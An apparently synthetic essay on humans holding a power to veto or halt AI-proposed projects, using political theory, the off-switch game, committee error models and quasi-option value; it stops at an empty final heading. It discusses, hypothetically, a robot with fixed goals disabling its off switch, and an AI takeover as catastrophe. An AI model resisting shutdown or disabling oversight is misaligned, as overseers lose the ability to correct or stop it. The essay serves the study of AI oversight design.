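# The power to block as insurance against irreversible catastrophe

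## What a power to block is, and two reasons for wanting one

A blocking power is the authority and the practical means to stop a proposal or a running activity, without the authority to choose what happens instead. The most familiar form is the veto, which a president can use against a bill and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can use against a resolution. Directive power is the power to propose actions and choose among them. Most institutions combine the two, but they could be separated if advanced AI systems, or organisations that run on them, made most of the proposals and people kept only the power to stop them.

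Whether people should be content with that arrangement depends partly on why the power to block is valuable. It may be valuable mainly as insurance against harms that could end civilization or permanently cripple it. Or it may be valuable because refusing is a way of governing oneself, even when nothing dangerous is being proposed.

Suppose an AI system draws up every large public project in a country, from power stations to vaccination programmes, and a council of citizens reads each plan. The council may refuse any project or stop one already running, but it may not amend a plan or propose its own. The AI system is the proposer, meaning whoever puts actions forward; a firm, a legislature or a single official could also be the proposer. The council is the holder of the blocking power. The reversion is what happens if the council refuses. Often things stay as they are, but not always. If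 the system proposes to rebuild an old dam, for example, a refusal leaves the country with a dam that gets weaker every year.

### Rejecting without choosing

Political theory has long distinguished blocking from directing. Montesquieu, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), separates a "power of resolving" from a "power of rejecting". Resolving includes both making rules on one's own authority and amending rules that others have made, which is why the council in the example may not amend. Rejecting is annulling what somebody else has resolved. A holder who can reject can also approve, but Montesquieu thought approval added nothing, since it only announces that the holder will not reject this time. If the council lets a hundred projects through, it has declined to stop each one, but it hasn't chosen any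 of them and may not know what else the system could have proposed.

Montesquieu would let hereditary nobles reject tax laws but not write them, because the nobles might be tempted to profit from such laws. He thought that a prince with the power to make laws would end liberty, but that a prince who could not reject them would soon lose his own powers to the legislature.

In *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau thought a body with no power except to block could be stronger for that reason. His model was the tribunes of the Roman plebs, officers who protected ordinary citizens against the magistrates. He wrote that such a body "can do nothing" but can prevent anything, and that it upsets the whole state if it is even slightly too strong.

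The real tribunes could also propose laws, and they used refusal to bargain. From 376 BC two of them, Licinius and Sextius, blocked the election of the yearly magistrates, and in 367 the patricians agreed that one of the two consuls each year would be a plebeian. A council that refused every project until the AI system proposed a park the council wanted would be doing much the same, and would have gained a crude directive power. The council in the example considers projects one at a time and does not bargain.

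Most present-day arrangements for AI mix the power to block with the power to direct. Developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering, to ask their users for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this blurs the line between user and overseer. The user who clicks "approve" usually set the task, so she has some directive power as well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a form of oversight built on that directive power. Unlike the council, the person overseeing the agent sets its agenda in advance, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back, and revises the agenda after inspecting the results. She can still step in during the work, but on terms she chose beforehand.

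Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models draws a line closer to Montesquieu's. Claude need not take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, even when its legitimate overseers direct it to. But if those overseers want to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should not resist by illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage. Under this guidance, humans' power to stop the model is more secure than their power to direct it.

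### Refusing, halting and undoing

A person who objects to a project can step in before it starts, while it runs or after it has finished. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system should, as appropriate, be able to decide not to use it, to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and to reverse its output. These abilities differ greatly in value when the harm can't be repaired.

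Suppose the AI system proposes to clean polluted farmland with an engineered bacterium that spreads by itself. Nobody knows yet that the bacterium would slowly ruin soils everywhere. If the council refuses, the bacterium stays in the laboratory and the reversion is that the farmland stays polluted. That is bad, but no worse than if the system had never made the proposal, and the council can get this outcome without being right about the biology.

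Halting works until the first release but does little afterward, because an order to stop releasing bacteria doesn't affect those already in the ground. The council therefore has to act before a point of no return, and it may not know where that point lies. A half-finished project can also be worse than either a finished one or none. Anthropic makes this point about Claude's own objections by comparing Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. Montesquieu went further and did not want the legislature to be able to halt the executive at all. He argued that the executive deals mostly in "momentary operations" and that the Roman tribunes had done "infinite mischief" by stopping them. Article 14 reflects a milder form of this worry by requiring the stop button to halt the system "in a safe state".

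Irreversible harm, by definition, cannot be undone. Even when harm is reversible, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state to return to. Repairing the soil would also be a large project, and the council may not propose projects, so it would have to wait for the AI system to suggest a repair. Blocking power in the strict sense therefore covers refusing and halting, and undoing usually needs directive power too.

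### Harm that is both irreversible and civilization-scale

An irreversible catastrophe is a harm on the scale of a civilization that no later decision can repair. A harm can have one of these features without the other. The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. No change of policy can bring the species back, but civilization carried on. The Black Death killed something like a third of Europe's people in a few years, perhaps more, yet European society recovered. Although nothing repaired the loss for the people who died, the society regained its capacity to feed people, pass on knowledge and correct its mistakes. The definition concerns the permanent loss of that capacity.

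Human extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible catastrophe, but there could be others. Anthropic counts a global takeover, by AI systems or by a group of people using them, among the most catastrophic outcomes it can think of. Most people might survive a takeover but have no way to reverse it. Irreversible catastrophe is a much higher threshold than the one in current proposals for shutting down AI systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says that under a 2026 bill in the US House, ten deaths from unintended AI conduct could trigger a government order.

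The definition leaves some cases unclear. A repair can be possible in principle but so slow or expensive that no one ever manages it. People also disagree about how much damage a civilization can take before it can no longer recover.

### The protection account

According to the protection account, the power to block is valuable because it prevents harm, above all irreversible catastrophe. Article 14 justifies human oversight in the same way, but for smaller harms. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

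The classic argument for the account is much older. In *The Federalist 73*, a newspaper essay of March 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution, Hamilton defended the president's power to send back a bill that both houses of Congress had passed, which Congress could still enact by a two-thirds vote in each house. Critics objected that a veto makes sense only if the president is wiser or more virtuous than the legislature. Hamilton replied that it makes sense as long as the legislature is fallible. Legislators can act out of faction, haste or the mood of the moment, and the more often people in different situations examine a measure, the less likely it is that the same passion or interest has misled all of them. By this reasoning, the council does not have to be cleverer than the AI system, but it must be able to catch some of the system's mistakes, so it cannot share all of them.

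A more awkward objection is that a power to prevent bad laws can also prevent good ones. Hamilton conceded this but argued that the bad laws a veto stopped would more than make up for the occasional good one it cost. He thought American legislatures passed too many laws and changed them too often, so an institution that tends to keep things as they are was more likely to do good than harm. He also expected presidents to use the veto sparingly, erring towards timidity rather than rashness, since even the King of Great Britain, who had far more influence, had not refused a bill for a very long time. A veto could also work without anyone using it, because legislators who expect opposition will often drop a bad measure.

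Hamilton cited his own state, New York, which had given its veto to a council made up of the governor, the chancellor and the judges of the supreme court. This council fairly closely resembles the one in the example, although its veto had the same weakness as the American one, that legislators could override it. In *Veto Message*, Clinton, who sat on the council as governor, explained the rejection of a bill that would have given both legislative and executive powers to a council of safety. Hamilton reported that the council had used its veto freely and often successfully, and that some of its fierce opponents had come to admire it. But he was an advocate of the veto, and he gave no count of the good and bad bills the council had stopped.

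That missing count matters because Hamilton's claim is about proportions. If most of the AI system's proposals are good and the council cannot tell good from bad, it will stop more good projects than bad ones. Hamilton also assumes that the reversion is tolerable, which was plausible for a country that already had more laws than he liked but is less so for the old dam. His reasoning is stronger for the protection account than for lawmaking, because a later legislature can repeal a bad law, while the protection account concerns harms that no later body can undo. Preventing one such harm might justify losing a great many good projects.

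Hamilton considered all this secondary, though. His "primary inducement" for the veto was to let the executive defend itself, since a president without a veto could lose his powers gradually, through successive acts, or all at once in a single vote. The council needs the same protection, because if it could not refuse a project that abolished the council, it would keep its power over other projects only until the AI system proposed abolishing it.

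### The self-government account, and a bridge nobody wants

According to the self-government account, the power to block is valuable because those who hold it share in ruling themselves, regardless of how much harm it prevents. Montesquieu supplied the underlying idea when he wrote that a free agent "ought to be his own governor". But he concluded from it that the people should make the laws through representatives, which is a much greater power than blocking laws.

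The two accounts often agree. Both imply that the council should be able to stop the bacterium. They differ when the AI system proposes a bridge to an island that people now reach by ferry. The bridge is safe, would cost less than the ferries, and would let ambulances arrive sooner. The council checks the figures, accepts them all, and refuses because its members like the island the way it is.

Someone who holds the protection account has to call this a false refusal, because the council stopped a proposal that would have done more good than harm. She might tolerate it, as Hamilton tolerated the loss of a few good laws, but only because she wants a council that will also stop the bacterium. She could reply that an unwanted bridge is itself a harm, but suppose the figures already include everyone's fondness for the ferries and still favor the bridge. For someone who holds the self-government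 account, the council does nothing wrong by refusing even then, because the power exists partly so that members can decide what kind of place to live in, and they do not owe the AI system a calculation when they do.

The disagreement affects how to set up the council. If the power is only for protection, there is a case for letting the council refuse only on grounds of danger, which would allow the bridge to be built. But if self-government matters in its own right, this rule removes much of what made the power worth having.

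Three problems limit the value of the power to block. First, false refusals lose the good a proposal would have done, which for a vaccination programme could mean many lives. Second, council members may favour the status quo simply because it is the status quo, and where the reversion is itself dangerous, as with the dam, their refusal could cause the disaster they were trying to avoid. Third, the council may miss a danger and approve a proposal that does more harm than good. It might misjudge a single project, or it might approve several hundred that each seem harmless but together leave the country unable to run without the AI system, a danger the council could not see in any one of them.

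## How a right to refuse lowers expected loss

Hamilton claimed that a veto is worth having even though it defeats some good laws, but he never calculated whether the benefit exceeds the loss. That depends on how often the holder blocks harmful proposals and good ones, and on how much is at stake each time. Computer scientists have analyzed much of this tradeoff using a model of a person, a robot and an off switch.

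### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot that has an action in mind and a human who can switch it off. U is the action's value to the human compared with switching the robot off, so U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U but cannot spell out her preferences in a form the robot could use. The robot has only probabilities for the values U might take.

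The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which gives her U. It can switch itself off, which gives her zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it, which gives her U, or switch the robot off, which gives her zero. When the robot waits, it is a proposer, the human holds a blocking power, and zero is the value of the reversion.

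Suppose that the human judges perfectly, and that the action is good on average, so that a robot with nobody to ask would go ahead. Waiting makes no difference when U is positive, because the human lets the action through. When U is negative, she presses the switch and gets zero instead of a loss. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once by

E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0),

which is the average size of the loss when there is one, multiplied by the probability that there is one. In other words, the right to refuse is worth the expected loss it averts. Take an action with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. On average it is worth 4. If the human can stop it in the bad case, it is worth 9, and the difference of 5 is 10% of 50.

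If the action is bad on average, a robot that cannot ask a human would switch itself off. Asking then helps because the human sometimes approves an action that the robot would have abandoned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human judges perfectly, the value of asking is the smaller of the expected loss prevented by blocking bad actions and the expected gain preserved by approving good ones. Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

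A right to refuse is valuable only because refusals are correlated with harm. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the off switch, it would stop good actions as readily as bad ones, and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing whichever of acting and not acting was better on average. A human's refusals are correlated with harm because she knows something the robot doesn't. This could be a fact about the world, so even a robot that understood her preferences completely could lack it.

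The game was designed to answer the slightly different question of whether a robot would leave its own off switch working. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is turned off. A robot that aims to maximise U but is unsure what U is has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a refusal is evidence that the action would be a mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found the same condition using a different model. Their human first reveals some of her preferences, for example by choosing between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her tastes from these choices. The robot had a reason to leave the switch alone only if it was still uncertain about her tastes.

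A working switch is worth the expected loss it averts for the human, whatever the robot's goal. The switch is more valuable when the robot's goals are harmful, but such a robot also has more reason to break it. Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is more willing to ask but worse at choosing what to ask about, and that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

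### A holder who makes mistakes

Real people aren't perfect judges, and the same paper gives an example where the right to refuse does harm. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, so almost every press of the switch would be a mistake.

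To study less extreme cases, the paper gives the human a probability of approving the action equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfect, and as β grows she gets closer to tossing a coin. With β = 1 she approves an action that would lose 1 about 27% of the time, but an action that would lose 5 less than 1% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², asking is worth

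σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her overruling not being random, and the second is the loss it would cause if it were as random as the lightning. The total is positive when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. It is negative with the toddler, because the car is nearly certain what to do and the toddler's choices have little to do with U.

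This picture of human error is generous about catastrophes, because it assumes that the human's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so she almost never approves anything terrible. A large disaster isn't necessarily easy to foresee. The soil bacterium could be much harder to recognise as a danger than a badly sited car park, since nobody has ever seen the harm it would do.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption and show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. (Their main theorem contains a misprint, but the last line of its proof has the right formula.) Benavoli and colleagues object that this model oddly describes a mistaken human as trying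 to minimise her own utility. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the calculation, because a wrong choice causes the same loss whatever the reason for it.

The five numbers lead directly to a test for the council. Let p be the share of proposals that are harmful, L the average loss from a harmful one, and B the average benefit of a good one. Let d be the chance that the council stops a harmful proposal and f its false-refusal rate, the chance that it stops a good one. If everything goes through, the average proposal is worth (1 − p)B − pL. If the council can refuse, the average is (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L. The second is larger than the first when

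d × p × L > f × (1 − p) × B.

A right to refuse lowers expected loss when the harm it averts is greater than the benefits it blocks. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is harmful, and that the council stops half of the harmful ones and 5% of the good ones. The averted harm then outweighs the lost benefits if the average harm is at least about 100 times the average benefit. If the council stops only a tenth of the harmful proposals, the harm has to be about 500 times the benefit. If it stops half of them but refuses only 1% of the good ones, 20 times is enough.

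Passing this test doesn't show that the council's judgement is any good. Where a harmful proposal could end civilization, L might be millions of times B, and even a council that refused at random would pass easily. That is because the test compares the council only with letting everything through. The council could also refuse everything, which is worth zero, and judging case by case is better than that only if

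(1 − f) × (1 − p) × B > (1 − d) × p × L.

With the same numbers as before, this holds as long as the average harm is less than about 1,900 times the average benefit. So the council's judgement is useful when the harm is between 100 and 1,900 times the benefit. It should let everything through below that range and refuse everything above it. If a council refuses at random, d equals f and there is no such range.

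Neither test accounts for the council's time or the value of waiting for information. The value of waiting strengthens the case for refusing a step that cannot be undone.

### A thousand proposals

The average harm can hide a mix of many small losses and one enormous one. In this invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 proposals: 799 would each gain 1, 200 would each lose 1, and one would lose 500. The council cannot tell beforehand which is which, but as before it stops half of the harmful proposals and 5% of the good ones.

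If everything goes through, the total is 799 − 200 − 500, or 99. The council's refusals reduce the ordinary harms by 100 and the large one by 250 on average, but they also reduce gains by 40. The total rises by 310, to 409.

In this example, most of the benefit comes from blocking the one catastrophic proposal. If that proposal would cause a loss of less than 200, more of the benefit would come from preventing ordinary harms. If it would cause a loss of more than about 1,300, the half of the risk that the council misses would outweigh everything else, and refusing all 1,000 proposals would be better than judging them one at a time.

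| Loss from the one large harm | Total if everything goes through | Total if the council judges each proposal | Total if the council refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 499 | 609 | 0 |
| 200 | 399 | 559 | 0 |
| 500 | 99 | 409 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −401 | 159 | 0 |
| 1,500 | −901 | −91 | 0 |

The catch rate determines how strongly the example supports the protection account's emphasis on catastrophe. Suppose the council still stops half of the ordinary harms but has only a 10% chance of recognising the large one. Refusal then saves just 50 on the catastrophe, and most of the council's protection comes from stopping ordinary harms such as bad roads and wasteful power stations. The large harm would matter more only if the catastrophe would cause a loss of more than 1,000.

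With β = 1, the error-prone human in the off-switch game is practically certain to stop the proposal that would lose 500. She also stops about 73% of the ordinary harms, saving 146, but she wrongly refuses 27% of the good proposals, losing 215. That is a net loss of about 69 on ordinary proposals, so her power to block is worth having only because it prevents the catastrophe. The council's power would be worth having even if nobody ever proposed anything catastrophic. Whether preventing catastrophe is the main reason for a blocking power therefore depends partly on whether people are better at spotting large dangers than small ones.

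The council's saving of 250 on the catastrophe is an average of two equally likely outcomes, saving 500 and saving nothing. An average is a reasonable guide when good years can make up for bad ones, but no good years follow an irreversible catastrophe. If every thousand proposals includes one that would end civilization, and the council has an even chance of catching each one, civilization's chance of surviving ten thousand proposals is 1 in 1,024. On average, the council's first miss comes in the second thousand proposals, while without the council civilization would end in the first thousand. A holder this fallible can only delay the end, unless catastrophic proposals are very rare or somebody else is checking too.

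### More than one holder

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how members' mistakes add up in organisations. In their hierarchy, a project needs approval from two bureaus in turn. In a polyarchy, such as a market with two firms, the second firm can still approve a project that the first rejected. If the individual judges are equally good in both, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. A group in which any member can veto a project behaves like the hierarchy, because everyone has to approve the project.

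Suppose three holders review each of the 1,000 proposals, any one of them can refuse, and their mistakes are independent. A good proposal passes one holder with probability 0.95, so it passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. A harmful proposal passes all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.

| Holders, any of whom can refuse | Good proposals that survive | Harmful proposals that pass | Total for the 1,000 proposals |
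|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 409 |
| 3 | 86% | 12.5% | 598 |
| 4 | 81% | 6% | 607 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.003% | 370 |

The overall result is best with four holders of the right to refuse. Four holders prevent most of the harm, and each additional holder mainly blocks good proposals. Fifteen holders block almost every dangerous proposal, but the overall result is worse than with only one holder.

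The best number of holders rises with the stakes. If the large harm meant a loss of a million instead of 500, the best number would be fifteen and the total would be about 340. At these stakes, the single council described earlier, which catches half of the dangers, would do better to refuse everything, but enough independent holders can make case-by-case judgement worthwhile again. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) reach a similar general result in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. In a committee of fixed size, the worse the mix of projects, the more members should have to approve a project before it goes ahead.

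Requiring everyone's approval is often the wrong rule. If it takes four refusals out of fifteen to stop a proposal, 99.5% of the good proposals survive and fewer than 2% of the harmful ones pass, which brings the total in the original example to about 782. That is more than twice the total when any one of the fifteen can refuse. But if the large harm would lose a million, a 2% chance of missing it is far too high, and the single-refusal rule is the best one for the fifteen. An individual veto therefore makes most sense where one miss would be ruinous, while for ordinary projects with this many judges it blocks too many good proposals.

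*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite case, where any member of a group can start something alone. For example, several scientists might each be able to publish a dangerous discovery, and all of them want only what is best for everyone. The one who most overestimates the benefit will publish, so the mistake becomes more likely as the number of scientists grows. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is off by a random amount, typically about 1 unit. If publishing would do 1 unit of harm, the chance that someone in a group of four publishes is about 50%.

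The same problem arises in reverse when any member can block an action. Bostrom and his co-authors cite the UN Security Council, though they accept that some vetoes there reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. In their model, at least one of five well-meaning veto holders would block a resolution worth 1 unit about 58% of the time. They suggest that each holder imagine being the only one who objects. If everyone else thinks the proposal is good, the lone objector has probably underestimated it, so she should block it only when it looks clearly bad to her. The more holders there are, the worse it should look before she blocks it.

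This advice would reduce false refusals, but holders who followed it would also catch fewer dangers. Sah and Stiglitz found something similar when they let judges choose their own standards. Bureaus in a hierarchy, where a second bureau checks each approval, set a lower standard than firms whose approval is final. A lower standard makes sense if each judge knows how careful the others are. But if each relies on checks the others aren't making, a group of fifteen could be less safe than one person who knows nobody else is checking.

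A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who acted without general consent have usually done good, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. If the reply is right, that is a reason not to let many people veto each other's initiatives. But history is weak evidence about the very largest risks, because people can only look back on a history in which their civilization survived.

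All the figures for several holders also depend on their mistakes being independent. If three holders read the same briefing and always reach the same verdict, they act as one holder, and half of the harmful proposals get through. They also block fewer good proposals than independent holders would. Correlated mistakes do the most damage when holders miss the same dangers but object to different good projects.

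Suppose that one harmful proposal in five has a flaw that no holder can see, perhaps because the AI system that wrote the plans doesn't know about it either. Each holder catches 62.5% of the other harmful proposals, so one holder still catches half overall. Three holders now let through 24% of the harmful proposals instead of 12.5%. Fifteen let through 20%, and adding more wouldn't help. If holders object to good projects for reasons of their own, fifteen of them still stop more than half of those projects. In the original example, the total for three holders is about 516, which is better than one holder's 409, but the total for fifteen is only 230.

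This makes more exact Hamilton's argument that a bill should pass before people in different situations. Fifteen council members who all rely on the AI system's own account of its projects provide little more protection than one of them would. A soil scientist with her own laboratory might add a good deal, even if her judgment is no better than theirs, because she could notice the one danger in five that they all miss. The catch rates here are only assumptions, and how often real overseers notice dangers would have to be measured.

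### Insurance and prevention

Economists distinguish insurance from prevention, and a power to block is a form of prevention, though people often describe it as insurance. It resembles insurance in that the holder accepts regular losses from false refusals, 40 per thousand proposals in the example, in return for protection against a rare and much larger loss.

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. With market insurance, a homeowner pays a premium and receives money if her house burns down. The fire is as likely and as destructive as before, but the insurer bears part of the cost. Self-insurance, such as installing a sprinkler, makes the loss smaller, while self-protection, such as safer wiring, makes it less likely. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, treat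 the last two as alternatives to buying health insurance, and Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply them to the security of whole countries.

Refusing a proposal before it starts is self-protection. If the council blocks half of the catastrophic proposals, a catastrophe becomes half as likely, but it is just as bad if it happens. Halting a project that is already running can be self-insurance, because it may limit the damage. Unlike home insurance, neither pays compensation after a loss. If the council refuses good projects for years and then misses a catastrophic one, it gets nothing back for the benefits it gave up.

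Prevention can be worth more where no insurance is available. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) describes a town without fire insurance that pays $12,000 a year for a fire engine to prevent one $10,000 fire a year. This can be worthwhile if the whole loss would fall on one household, because people may gladly pay more than the average damage to avoid being that household. The engine would be harder to justify if the town could share the loss through an insurance pool. A civilization that loses everything has nobody outside it to share the loss. The council's test may therefore undervalue refusal if L and B are sums of money. If they already measure how much people's lives would be affected, adding a premium would count the same thing twice.

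Cook and Graham mainly study things that money cannot replace, such as a person's health or the life of a child. They measure the value of such a thing in two ways. The ransom is the most that its owner would pay to keep it. The compensation is the payment that would leave her as well off without it as she was with it. The ransom can never be more than everything she owns, but there may be no sum large enough to compensate her.

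This explains why people may want a lot of prevention but very little insurance against the same loss. Parents might give up almost everything to save their child's life, but few would want to be richer if the child died. Cook and Graham conclude that a household would insure each member for roughly the income that person brings in, and a dependent child for a negative amount.

Human extinction is an extreme case of this. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so the loss can only be prevented. L is also difficult to measure. Cook and Graham argue that the right value for public protection lies somewhere between the ransom and the compensation. For a polluted field, both are ordinary sums, and the council could estimate them well enough to see whether its refusals are worth their cost. For extinction, the ransom is at most everything people now own, and the compensation has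 no upper limit. A survey of what people would pay to prevent extinction could therefore set a minimum for L, but it could not show how much larger L should be.

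## Why harm that cannot be undone favours refusal

So far we have assumed that the council's refusals are final, so a good project that it refuses is lost. In practice, the AI system might propose the project again once people know more about it. A mistaken refusal then only delays a good project, whereas a mistaken approval can cause irreversible harm. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wilderness worked out what this difference is worth.

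### The value of not deciding yet

Suppose the AI system proposes to flood a valley for a hydroelectric reservoir. The valley has a plant that may contain a valuable medicine and that nobody has managed to grow elsewhere. The electricity would be worth 10 in the first decade. In the second decade the reservoir would bring a gain of 20 if the plant is worthless, but a loss of 30 if it is valuable, because the flood would have destroyed it. The two cases are equally likely, and during the first decade a laboratory will find out which is true.

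| Council's choice | First decade | Second decade, plant worthless | Second decade, plant valuable | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 10 | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse now, decide after the study | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If the council waits, it is certain to lose the first decade's electricity, worth 10, but it avoids an average loss of 15, half of the possible loss of 30. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

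Arrow and Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to the extra value of not yet taking an irreversible step when waiting will bring useful information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate it by comparing two councils that both refuse for now. One will use the laboratory's results, so refusing is worth 10 to it. The other will ignore them, so refusing is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference, 10. A council that forgot about the study would compare 5 with 0 and approve the reservoir. If it charged the reservoir 10 for the lost chance to learn, the 5 would become −5, and it would correctly refuse. (Usage varies. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the name to the advantage of waiting over the better of the two immediate choices, which here is 5.)

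Quasi-option value is never negative, but the benefits of acting now can outweigh it. If the first decade's electricity were worth 20, approving now would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 10. Arrow and Fisher themselves warned that an irreversible action can be the right one.

The case for waiting until the study is done does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that choosing the best option in each case gives an average at least as high as choosing one option for all cases. A council that decides after the study can take 20 if the result is good and 0 instead of −30 if it is bad, which averages 10. A council that decides beforehand can only choose between 0 and −5, the average of 20 and −30, for the second decade.

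Irreversibility still matters. If the council could drain the reservoir after ten years and get the plant back, approving now would be worth 20, and a power to halt would be enough protection. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. If draining the reservoir would cut the loss from 30 to less than 20, the council should approve.

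The council's earlier test is also easier to pass if a project can be proposed a second time. In the first example of that test, the average harm had to be at least about 100 times the average benefit. But refusing a good reservoir for one decade loses only 10 of the 30 it is worth over two decades. If every false refusal lost a third of the benefit, the average harm would need to be only about 33 times the average benefit.

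When the possible harm is enormous, refusal can be justified even without the prospect of learning more. If the flood had an even chance of losing three million instead of 30, the council would refuse even if nobody was studying the plant. The study would then be a reason not to make the refusal permanent, because it might show that the reservoir was safe. Waiting for information matters more to the immediate decision when the catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, giving up the first decade's electricity would be worthwhile only if the disaster would lose more than 10,000.

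### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting is worth 10 only if somebody does the study and the AI system then proposes the reservoir again. The council cannot order either, because it has no directive power. If the system drops the project, refusing is worth 0, and the council would have done better to approve. It could refuse on condition that the system comes back with laboratory results, but that would be bargaining, as the Roman tribunes did. The protection account therefore gives a reason to let the council demand information as well as refuse.

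Studies also miss valuable medicines. Suppose the laboratory would recognise one only half of the time. Finding nothing would then make the plant less likely to be valuable, but wouldn't rule it out. Waiting would be worth 2.5, less than the 5 from approving now. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the laboratory would recognise more than two in three valuable plants.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. Suppose the doubt is instead about the valley's soil, which might release enough mercury under water to ruin the fisheries downstream permanently, and nobody can find out without flooding it. With the same numbers as before, waiting is worth 0 and going ahead is worth 5. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this kind of learning strengthens the case for some development, but they doubt it is common where the main uncertainty is about environmental harm. An oil company may have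 to drill to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study a wild plant without flooding its valley.

They also ask how much development is needed to learn whether a project is harmful. The AI system could first flood one side valley, a tenth of the area. If this showed reliably whether flooding the whole valley would be harmful, the trial would be worth 9.5, nearly as much as a perfect laboratory study. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of showing the harm, it would be worth 0.5, because a trial that showed no harm would not be enough to justify flooding the rest. Some projects, such as releasing a bacterium that spreads by itself, cannot be limited to a small trial, because the bacterium could escape from a single field.

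### When refusing also loses something for good

The council can safely wait for the laboratory because a decade without the reservoir does no lasting damage. If the delay caused a permanent loss of more than 5, the council would have two irreversible losses to compare, and approving now would be better.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two conflicting ways to keep options open in climate policy. A country that expects to learn more about global warming might emit less for now, in case the damage turns out to be permanent. But it might also spend less on equipment for cutting emissions, since it cannot recover the money if the equipment proves unnecessary.

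Some economists had taken Arrow and Fisher's result to mean that the prospect of better information calls for deeper cuts in emissions today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming does not meet the mathematical conditions on which that argument relied. In the working-paper version, they also adapted a numerical climate model and found that, for most of the values they tried, cuts should be smaller when better information is on its way. Part of the explanation may be that a country can make up for some extra emissions by cutting more later, but can't recover money it has already spent on cuts. The prospect of learning can therefore favour either deeper or smaller cuts today. This isn't an argument against cutting emissions, for which there may be ample reason already.

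Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result. It holds for all-or-nothing decisions, which are the kind the council makes, and they argue that it also holds for most decisions about how much to do. But they define the effect as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility, which isn't always the smallest commitment. For example, a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later may want more machines if it expects to learn its product's price before hiring. Refusing the reservoir keeps both options open, but refusing to repair the old dam may close one of them.

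Few people have tried to measure quasi-option value. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified preserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation they wanted for committing at once, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The value of waiting evidently varies a good deal from case to case.

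### Adopting a risky technology gradually

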